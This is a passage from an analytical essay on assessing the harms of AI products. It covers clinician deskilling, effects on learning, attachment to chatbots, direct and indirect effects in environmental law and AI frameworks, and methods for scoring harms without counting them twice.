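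The patients also differed. In the AI-off procedures, the share of men rose from 38 to 45 per cent and the median age fell from 62 to 59. The larger share of men should have raised detection, since men have more adenomas, while the lower age should have reduced it. But age alone can't explain much of the drop in detection. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 per cent of younger ones. The share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points for age to lower the overall rate by 6 points, and a three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift.

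When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the centres introduced AI. But they could adjust only for recorded differences. More than a third of the patients had no known reason for referral, and people from a waiting list may have been healthier in unrecorded ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some distortion of this kind probably remains. She also notes that it is unclear whether the centres assigned all the later AI-off patients at random.

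Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of procedures nearly doubled, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Total workload may have risen less than that, because the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that the centres had stopped doing. The best check would be withdrawal time, which is how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

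With the AI tool running, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was higher than the 22.4 per cent on days without it, but lower than the 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. Perhaps the patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered detection with or without the tool. Or perhaps the endoscopists had become worse at searching, and the AI only partly made up for it. Centres that never got the tool could have shown which explanation was right, since a change in patients or workload would have lowered their rates too. The study lacked this comparison, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and lists time trends, case mix and season as other possible explanations.

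Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that clinicians with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If an endoscopist could still find the adenoma by looking as carefully as she used to, she has lost vigilance rather than skill.

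van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, offer a kinder reading that they call "skill reallocation". If the AI reliably watches for growths, endoscopists may practise that part of the job less and attend more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish team described its own work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

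A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the endoscopist lost a skill or stopped paying attention, but the remedies differ. A reminder might help with a lapse in attention, while a lost skill needs practice.

### Taking the AI away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

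| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced endoscopists** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven inexperienced endoscopists** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group found significantly more polyps while using AI. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before, so Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill.

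This conflicts less with the Polish result than it seems. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes people less vigilant and the effect wears off once they stop using it, both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest something similar. They also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they would have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones, where the Polish decline may have been.

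The Norwegian finding of no deskilling is also imprecise. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so it doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also been learning on the job for about a year and a half by then, which could have hidden a loss.

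A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness. For three years, it followed a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved. But people can improve for other reasons over three years, so AI might have slowed their progress without anyone noticing.

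The three studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to lose skill permanently after a few months of using AI, though they don't rule this out. A temporary drop in performance on days without AI is still plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one study with serious confounding.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

Suppose the Polish figure is right, and endoscopists who use AI find adenomas in 6 fewer patients per hundred when it is off. That could still be a price worth paying if they find enough extra adenomas when it is on. Let *s* be the share of procedures done with AI and *g* the number of percentage points by which AI raises detection above the level before anyone had it. The net change in detection is then:

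*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × 6

The gain and the loss cancel when *s* × *g* = (1 − *s*) × 6, so *s* = 6 / (*g* + 6).

Trials give very different values for *g*. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which detection was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it, a gain of 8 points. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of experienced endoscopists, reports 34.5 per cent with AI and 32.9 per cent without it, a gain of 1.6 points that could easily be due to chance.

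| Gain with AI on | Share of procedures needed to break even | Net change if half use AI | Net change if all use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8 points** | 43% | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| **1.6 points** | 79% | −2.2 | +1.6 |

A hospital that used AI in half of its colonoscopies would therefore come out ahead in the first case and behind in the second. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If it were 1.6 points, the lower end of the Polish confidence interval, the hospital would break even by using AI in 17 per cent of colonoscopies in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. If it were 10.5 points, the upper end, those figures would rise to 57 and 87 per cent.

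The trials used to estimate *g* compare procedures with and without AI, but the endoscopists doing the procedures without it may also have been using AI on other patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have lowered detection in the comparison groups and made AI look better than it is. If the endoscopists in the 44 trials had already lost 6 points, their original rate would have been 42.7 per cent instead of 36.7, the true gain would be only 2 points, and a hospital would need to use AI for 75 per cent of procedures to break even. The same correction to the German trial would leave detection with AI 4.4 points below the original rate, so no amount of AI use would break even. Zhou replies that supporting Budzyń and colleagues' hypothesis would require checking which endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

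At the Polish centres, for example, detection on days with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. Across all days, the rate fell from 28.4 per cent before AI to about 24 per cent afterwards. At face value, using AI more often would have reduced the loss, but even using it every day would not have removed it. However, if a change in patients or workload caused some of the drop, the difference between the two periods doesn't measure AI's effect either.

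Randomising whole hospitals avoids much of this difficulty. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, which randomised groups of patients by facility. Detection rose by 4 points at facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. If those figures include the colonoscopies that adopting facilities did without AI, they already reflect any loss of skill, so there is no need to estimate *g* and the loss separately. The result suggests that the gains in detection from AI outweighed any loss of skill, at least in that system and over that period.

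Even when gains and losses in detection break even, some patients are harmed, and they are different people from those who benefit. With a gain of 8 points and AI in 43 per cent of procedures, about 3.4 more patients out of every hundred overall have an adenoma found on AI-on days, and about 3.4 fewer on AI-off days. An assessor using Richens and colleagues' measure of expected harm would report both numbers, and might ask whether the hospital could avoid the losses by using AI for everyone.

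The calculation also treats all adenomas as equally important. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that endoscopists in the study found more large adenomas without AI, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths, as the letter suggests, but the researchers matched patients instead of randomising them, so the group examined without AI may have had more cancers to find. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the technology, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths, so assessors can only guess how many lives a change in detection rates would save or lose.

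### If the AI is always on

When *s* is 1, every colonoscopy uses AI, so the second half of the formula is zero. The endoscopists' loss of skill then does not harm patients, however large it is. Is there any other reason to object to the loss?

In practice *s* never quite reaches 1, because systems break down. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, mentions cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems. But rare breakdowns make little difference to the average. If AI adds 8 points and is unavailable for 1 per cent of procedures, the net gain is still about 7.9 points. Even if endoscopists had become so dependent on AI that they found nothing without it, they would lose 36.7 points on 1 per cent of procedures, and the net gain would still be about 7.6. A hospital can also postpone most colonoscopies until the system is working again. Breakdowns are a stronger objection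 in emergency medicine, where patients can't wait.

Mistakes that nobody notices are a more serious worry. An endoscopist who waits for the AI's marks will miss whatever the AI misses. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry particularly about serrated growths, which look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to spot. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. This kind of skill loss causes harm while the AI is running, so it would show up as a smaller *g*. Today's trials may not detect it, because most endoscopists in them learned to search before they had AI. Endoscopists trained with AI from the start might have a lower *g*, but only a trial that included them would detect this.

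Both objections are about patients. Someone might also object on behalf of the clinicians, who may need the skill for their careers. Losing it might also be bad for them in itself, depending on one's theory of well-being. Detection rates can't show whether the loss harms clinicians, but interviews might show what clinicians think they are losing.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 radiation oncology staff, including 15 doctors, at a hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning cancer treatment. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they asked people to think aloud as they worked. Planning became 15 per cent faster and staff felt more confident, so the tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures. But after a few months, some staff began to say things like "My intuition is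 rusting". One specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly, and others feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice".

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' skills had atrophied, but their interviews are better evidence that clinicians *felt* less skilled. Interviews can pick up changes that a hospital's performance figures miss, but people often misjudge their own abilities, and a doctor who feels rusty may still do well when tested. A more convincing study would ask the same doctors to plan some treatments without AI before the tool arrived and again a year later, and have colleagues mark the plans without knowing when each was made.

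Still, the remark about bystanders is evidence of a worry that a skill test would miss. A doctor who fears becoming a bystander is concerned about her own place in the work, and more accurate AI wouldn't reassure her. Her unhappiness is a harm on any theory of well-being. If she wants her own judgement to count in her work, a desire theorist will say she is worse off when it no longer does, even if her patients do better.

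### Learning less and losing a skill

The endoscopists risked losing a skill they already had, but students and junior staff often haven't acquired the skill yet and may never do so. Researchers can show that someone has lost a skill by comparing her unaided performance with her own earlier performance. To show that she has learned less, they need to compare her with similar people who studied without AI, because she may have improved since the start and still have learned less than she would have without it.

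*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, pupils practised problems and then took an exam without notes or AI. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Some also had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints instead of answers.

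Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Those with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and about the same as the no-AI group in the exam. The pupils who did worse didn't realise they had learned less. Good practice scores and pupils' own impressions are therefore not reliable evidence of learning.

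The trial is good evidence that one chatbot design reduced learning, and a different design largely removed the problem. It doesn't show that pupils lost skills they already had, because the exam covered material they had just been taught. Each exam also came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could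 have been due to chance.

Both results involve the number 17, but in different units. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 17 percentage points, about a quarter of the no-AI group's score. Bastani and colleagues' figure is 17 per cent of the comparison group's score. Shen and Tamkin's trial is also much smaller, so its estimate is less precise.

None of the programmers lost a skill, since none had used Trio before, and all of them may have learned something. The worry is that people who can't find errors in code will later be poorly equipped to check code that an AI has written. Some AI users did well on the quiz, particularly those who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of using AI, so these programmers may have done well because they were more eager to learn.

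A larger set of trials, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, comes closer to testing skills people already have. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), they gave some of 1,222 participants an AI assistant for tasks such as math and reading comprehension, then took it away. After about ten minutes with the assistant, these participants did worse on their own and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

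It is more likely that people became less willing to make an effort, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of the endoscopists, than that they forgot how to do arithmetic in ten minutes. If so, some of what researchers call deskilling may be a short-lived reluctance to work hard after a machine has made things easy. That reluctance could still lead to lasting skill loss if people avoid practice for years, but a trial this short can't show that. Researchers could distinguish reluctance from skill loss by testing people again after a week without AI and by paying some of them for correct answers. If the payment closed the gap, they still had the skill.

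AI can also help people learn more. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. Each of the 194 students tried both, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. This is consistent with the Turkish trial, which also found that design mattered. The finding that AI reduces learning is therefore too general for an assessor to apply to a product she hasn't tested.

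### Attachment to chatbots

Dependence is harder to measure than skill because researchers can't test it with an exam. They usually ask people how attached they feel to a chatbot, how often they want to use it and how they would feel without it. The answers can show that people are dependent, but researchers need separate measures of well-being to show whether dependence harms them.

In one of the largest trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as being unable to cut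 down.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. The researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so even this result, the most suggestive of harm from dependence, doesn't show that heavier use was the cause. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, a chatbot may leave people with less time for their friends, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

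In the more informative randomised comparisons, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than people who could talk about anything. If dependence on the chatbot were the main cause of loneliness, we would expect the less dependent group to be less lonely. This is only weak evidence against a causal link, because the effects were small and the topics could affect loneliness in other ways.

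Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested attachment more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Their trials involved 3,532 people, some of whom used an AI system for a month. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how "relationship-seeking" it was, meaning how much it behaved as though it wanted a bond with the user. They assigned these levels at random, so any difference in attachment came from the model's behaviour and not from the kind of person who likes companion apps.

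A moderately relationship-seeking model appealed to users most and produced the most attachment, while a more strongly relationship-seeking version was less appealing and produced less attachment. Users were more inclined to see a relationship-seeking model as a friend than as a tool. People also showed signs of continuing to want to use the AI, but a month of use had no discernible benefit for their emotional or social health.

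So attachment grew without a gain in well-being. This counts against a common defence of companion apps, that people become attached to them because they benefit from them. The attachment resembles the desire created by Parfit's imaginary drug, which gives no pleasure. A hedonist would say that the attachment did the users no good, and would ask what else they could have done with the time.

But the absence of a benefit isn't a harm. If the average user is as happy, healthy and sociable after a month of growing attached as she would have been otherwise, the attachment hasn't yet harmed her in any way that these measures can detect. The evenings it took up may have been ones she would have spent with a friend or just watching television. A month is also a short time for friendships to change, and a few people may have fared badly even if the average user didn't.

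Neither trial shows harm from dependence itself. Fang and colleagues found that dependence and loneliness often occur together, but not that one causes the other. Kirk and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can cause attachment, but found no resulting loss of well-being. To isolate the effect of dependence, researchers would have to vary how attached people become while keeping their hours of use the same. If the more attached group then saw less of their friends or felt worse, lost time couldn't explain the difference. The researchers could then withdraw the chatbot from a random half of each group to see whether attached users coped worse without it.

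Such a trial could establish only instrumental harms, such as loneliness or distress on losing access. If dependence is bad in itself for people who would reject it on reflection, a well-being questionnaire won't detect it, because those people can still feel well. To detect it, researchers would also have to tell users what the trial had found about how the model made them attached, and ask whether they still wanted to be. An assessor could learn more from asking Ruth that question, and from seeing how she does without the app for two weeks, than from asking how much she likes it.

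## Scoring direct and indirect harms without counting them twice

An assessor who has measured distress, lost money, weakened skills and attachment still has to combine them into a judgement about the product. Adding them up can count one harm twice, because one measurement already includes another, and can miss harms that arrive late or through other people. Many frameworks try to avoid missing these harms by sorting harms into direct and indirect, a distinction long used in environmental impact assessment.

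### Direct, indirect and cumulative effects

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before they approve them. It doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which the Act had set up to advise the President, issued rules on what agencies should describe. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) gives the definitions:

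- **Direct effects** are those an action causes at the same time and place.
- **Indirect effects** come later or farther away but are still reasonably foreseeable, such as population growth that a project brings about.
- **Cumulative impact** is the action's own impact added to that of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. It can come from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

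"Direct" means something different here than in the smoker's case, where it described the causal path. Suppose a translator's French fades over ten years because she lets a machine do her work. The loss is direct in the causal sense, because no one else's choice comes between it and her use of the machine, but under the 1978 rules it would be indirect because it comes late. Assessors who borrow the environmental categories should say which meaning they are using.

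The rules have changed several times since. A 2020 version (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) repealed the definition of cumulative impact. Under it, agencies were generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or resulted from a long causal chain. It also excluded effects that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". Applied to AI products, that clause would excuse the shopping app that manipulated Tom, because a rival was about to do the same. The Council on Environmental Quality (2022) then restored direct, indirect and cumulative effects to the definition of effects.

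None of these versions is still in force. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalised the removal of every version of the Council's rules on 8 January 2026. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), the Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts the following month. The Council said it had no authority to bind other agencies once President Trump had revoked the 1977 order behind the rules. This reason concerns legal authority and has no bearing on whether indirect harms matter.

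### The Seven County decision

The US Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies have to study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would link the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network, so that its crude oil could reach refineries in states such as Louisiana and Texas. The Surface Transportation Board approved the line after publishing an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued because the Board hadn't examined in detail the effects of the extra drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. A federal appeals court agreed and threw out the approval.

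On 29 May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. As Howe reports in *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's decisions about how far to trace a project's indirect effects and whether to analyse other projects "separate in time or place". The Board didn't have to study the drilling and refining, because other parties would start those projects, if anyone did, and the Board had no power over them. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board couldn't lawfully have rejected the railway over what other people would do with the oil.

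Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the majority still expected agencies to study some indirect effects, including some that fall outside a project's territory or appear later. The majority also mentioned that an agency might have to consider a separate project, such as a housing development built beside a ski resort at the same time. But it denied that an agency is responsible for an effect just because the effect is foreseeable. On Columbia Law School's reading, it also matters whether the effect is relevant to the agency's decision and whether the agency has the authority to prevent or reduce it.

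The Council has since interpreted the ruling more broadly, in guidance that isn't binding. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, it told agencies in September 2025 that they needn't analyse other projects if those projects are separate in time or place, or if a third party would have to start them.

Companies involved in AI differ in how much authority they have to prevent its harms. An internet provider that has to carry all lawful traffic is much like the Board, because it can't refuse to carry a chatbot's messages even if they harm people. The developer of Ruth's chatbot can rewrite the messages or stop sending them at night. If being unable to prevent an effect is the reason for leaving it out, the developer can't use that reason, even for harms that reach people through several steps. The ruling also covers only what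 an agency has to study, and oil drilling does the same damage whether or not the Board describes it.

### What AI frameworks count as harm

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers governments a shared definition of an AI incident. It defines one as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations; and harm to property, communities or the environment. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the definition unchanged.

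The word "indirectly" means that an assessor can't dismiss a harm just because it came about through someone else. But the OECD papers use the distinction in three ways:

| Where it appears | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of an incident** | The system leads to the harm by itself (not spelled out) | The system leads to the harm through something else (not spelled out) |
| **Dimensions of harm (2024)** | Harm to individuals | Harm to a group, society, the environment or the public interest |
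| **Links between system and incident (2025)** | The system causes the incident, contributes to it or fails to act | People over-rely on the system, misuse it or make mistakes with it, or the system doesn't comply with the law |

Suppose a doctor accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool suggests, and the patient gets worse. The harm is direct under the second row, because it falls on an individual, and indirect under the third, because the doctor relied too much on the tool. A scorer who gave indirect harms less weight would get different totals depending on which row she used.

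Dependence enters the OECD's scheme through the same example. Perset and colleagues list over-reliance as a way an incident can come about, so it is a cause of harm rather than a type of harm. Neither paper names deskilling. Manipulation has no category of its own, though Perset and Aranda mention the "manipulation of electoral preferences" as something AI may make worse. Someone who reports an incident can tick "human autonomy" as a principle connected with it, but not as a type of harm. Ruth's bad nights would count as psychological harm. The chatbot's bypassing of her judgement would count only if it violated her rights or if someone wrote it in under "other".

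The OECD papers give no weights. The reporting form has five levels of severity, from hazard to disaster, and each country decides what counts as serious.

Other frameworks differ mainly in how many of these harms they name. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in January 2023, groups harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems, and its categories don't name manipulation, deskilling or dependence. A 2024 companion document on generative AI treats over-reliance and emotional entanglement as risks. The framework leaves organisations to decide how much risk they will tolerate. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and societies and documenting the assessment. Organisations that use it set their own scale of impact, so whoever does the scoring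 largely decides how much weight to give a lost skill.

Microsoft's guide to harms modelling, written for its software teams and customers, listed behavioural exploitation and the decline of skills among possible harms. It included over-reliance on automation both as a harm in its own right and as the reason skills decline, so a team that scored every entry would count some losses twice. The guide gave teams four factors to consider for each harm (severity, scale, probability and frequency) but no formula for combining them.

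The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as violations of privacy. Perset and colleagues describe its scheme as one of two that a public database of AI incidents uses to classify its entries. Whether a harm is tangible has no bearing on whether it is intrinsic. Financial loss is tangible, but it is bad only because of what it leads to. Ruth's dread was bad in itself even though it was intangible. A scheme that gives more weight to harms people can observe may therefore favour those that are only instrumental.

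### Severity multiplied by likelihood

Perset and Aranda describe risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. Many organisations rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. This method is quick and suits sudden accidents, but it can understate harms that are spread thinly, build up slowly or are hard to trace.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can understate a harm spread thinly across many people. Suppose a study assistant is almost certain to leave each of 2 million pupils slightly worse at constructing an argument. It scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, or 5 when multiplied. Suppose also that a medicine-reminder app has a one-in-five chance of a fault that would seriously injure ten people. It scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, or 10 when multiplied, so it looks twice as bad. But if each pupil loses half a unit of well-being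 and each injured person loses 2,000 units, the assistant does 1,000,000 units of harm, while the app's expected harm is 0.2 × 10 × 2,000, or 4,000.

The scores put the two products in the wrong order because they leave out how many people are affected. They also treat ranks as quantities, although a severity of 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 1. Some philosophers will answer that no number of tiny losses can outweigh a grave injury, so the app really is worse. They may be right, but an assessor should reach that view by reasoning, which she can't do if the score omits the 2 million pupils.

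Slow harms can go undetected when reviews are frequent and each measures only the change since the last. If analysts lose 2 points of skill a year and a firm investigates only drops of 5 points or more since the last annual review, no review will trigger an investigation, even though the analysts will have lost 20 points after ten years. Perset and Aranda allow for such cases by including a "series of events" in their definition, so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents is less suited to them because it finds incidents in news reports, which rarely cover a gradual loss of skill. Such a loss also has no obvious place on the monitor's severity scale, which Perset and colleagues say mostly concerns physical harm, running from hazard through injury to death.

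The usual mistake with harms that are hard to trace is to enter zero for anything unproven, which treats weak evidence of harm as good evidence of safety. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points after AI was introduced, but the patients and workload had changed too. If an assessor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI caused the whole fall, and a 60 per cent chance that it caused none of it, they should enter an expected loss of 2.4 percentage points.

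### When to discount an indirect harm

One good reason to count distant harms for less is that a long chain of events can break at any step. In another invented example, a trainee lawyer relies on an AI assistant, and there is a 50 per cent chance that she never learns to check a contract properly. If she doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that she misses a serious error, then a 50 per cent chance that the error matters to the client, and then a 20 per cent chance that nobody can fix it. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 per cent. If the client would lose 10,000 units, the expected harm is 100 units.

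The estimate is also uncertain, because if each of the four figures could be half or double its stated value, the answer could be anywhere from about 6 to 1,600. That uncertainty is a reason to report the range, but it justifies discounting the estimate against a measured loss only if people tend to guess too high. They may well do so, since someone looking for harm will follow a chain of effects until it reaches a disaster and ignore the chains that end well. The 1978 environmental rules guarded against this by including beneficial effects. In the lawyer's case, her assistant might also catch errors that she would have missed.

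An assessor who assumes that nobody downstream will act will exaggerate the harm. The client's own lawyer may read the contract, for example, and the trainee's employer may notice her weakness and train her. Other people's choices also affect responsibility. Developers often treat harm that their system helps someone else do as less their fault than harm the system does itself.

None of this makes the client's loss less bad once it happens. The 1 per cent already includes the chance that other people step in, so halving the expected harm from 100 to 50 because it is "indirect" would discount it twice. An assessor who thinks the developer is only partly to blame should record that in a separate column for responsibility.

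Before the Seven County ruling, Legal Planet's *The Seven County Case and the Limits of Causation Under NEPA* (2025) described an article by legal scholars who argued against artificial limits on the effects agencies must consider. The Court gave agencies more freedom than those scholars wanted, but their argument applies well to scoring. A fixed cut-off, such as "no more than two steps" or "no more than one year", would exclude the lawyer's client and most skill loss, however likely or serious. It would be better to stop following a chain of effects when the remaining expected harm is too small to change the decision.

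### An invented example: 10,000 manipulated users

Suppose an app manipulates 10,000 users into buying things. For 9,500 of them, nothing bad follows. The other 500 get into debt, and each ends up 40 units worse off. Let one unit be as bad as one miserable evening. The downstream harm is:

500 × 40 = 20,000

If being manipulated is also bad in itself, each of the 10,000 users has suffered that harm, including those who lost nothing else. If its size is *w* units per person, the intrinsic harm totals 10,000 × *w*, which equals the downstream harm when *w* = 2. So the assessor has to judge whether being manipulated into a purchase is, in itself, as bad as two miserable evenings. If it is worse, most of the app's harm is intrinsic, even though 95 per cent of users never notice anything wrong. If it is only as bad as a few wasted minutes, the intrinsic harm adds little to the total.

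Nobody has measured *w*, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Comparisons like the one between Ruth and Joan might suggest whether *w* is more than zero, but they can't give a weight that holds for every case. An assessor who considers anything from 0.1 to 5 reasonable gets an intrinsic total between 1,000 and 50,000. It seems more honest to publish the break-even value of 2 and let readers judge whether *w* is higher or lower.

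The number of people is also uncertain. The 10,000 may include people who received a manipulative message but ignored it. Suppose the app affected the reasoning of only 3,000. If attempted manipulation isn't harmful in itself, the intrinsic harm is 3,000 × *w*, and the break-even value rises to about 6.7.

The assessor may also doubt that manipulation is bad in itself, since hedonists deny it. One way to handle this moral uncertainty is to multiply the intrinsic harm by her credence *p*, the probability she assigns to the intrinsic view. The expected intrinsic harm is then *p* × *w* × 10,000, which equals the downstream harm when *w* = 2 / *p*.

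| Credence in the intrinsic view | Break-even value of *w* |
|---|---|
| **100%** | 2 |
| **50%** | 4 |
| **10%** | 20 |

If we have 50 per cent credence that being manipulated is bad in itself, it would have to be as bad as four miserable evenings for the intrinsic total to reach 20,000. The downstream harm doesn't need to be discounted for this uncertainty, because every theory of well-being can treat 40 miserable evenings as bad.

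Weighting by credence ensures that a doubtful harm still counts for something. If assessors instead acted on whichever view seemed more likely, a small difference in credence could change the result greatly. With *w* at 4, an assessor with 49 per cent credence in the intrinsic view would record no intrinsic harm, and one with 51 per cent would record 40,000 units.

But this method assumes that a hedonist and someone who values autonomy can measure harm in the same units, and it isn't obvious what would make a unit of lost autonomy equal to an evening of misery. An extreme view can also dominate the total. If an assessor has only 1 per cent credence in a theory that counts being manipulated as a harm of 1,000 units, she must still add 100,000 units to the total, five times the downstream harm. An assessor who uses credences should therefore also show the total without them, so that readers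 can see how much depends on a view she thinks is probably false.

### Counting each harm once

So far the 40 units have covered only debt and what follows from it. Suppose that researchers had instead asked the 500 indebted users how much worse off they were, and that their answers included something for having lost control of their own decision. If the lost control accounts for 2 of the 40 units and *w* is also 2, then adding 20,000 and 20,000 counts those 2 units twice for each of the 500. The correct total is:

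10,000 × 2 + 500 × (40 − 2) = 39,000

The naive total of 40,000 is 1,000 too high. The error is small because few users got into debt. If all 10,000 had, the naive total would be 420,000 and the correct total 400,000.

The mistake is slightly harder to spot when the score is weighted by credence. Suppose *w* is 4, the assessor's credence is 50 per cent, and the 40 units include 4 for lost autonomy. Her credence halves the disputed harm in one place, but the 40 units still include it in full, which she may not notice. Taking it out of them gives 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 + 500 × 36, or 38,000, while the uncorrected total is again 40,000.

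To find out what the 40 units contain, researchers could ask similar people to rate the same debt after an honest sales pitch. If these people rate the loss at 38 units, the manipulation seems to account for the other 2. But some or all of that difference may be anger at having been tricked. Anger is unpleasant, so it belongs with the downstream harm, and even a hedonist would count it. Lost autonomy is a different harm because people can lose autonomy without feeling anything, so questionnaires should measure it separately from anger.

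The forms and categories that assessors use can also lead to double counting. The OECD's reporting form allows several types of harm for one incident, and Perset and Aranda note that a copyright violation may fall under both legal obligations and property. This overlap is harmless in a report meant to describe what happened, but if someone scored each type of harm and added up the scores, one loss could count two or three times.

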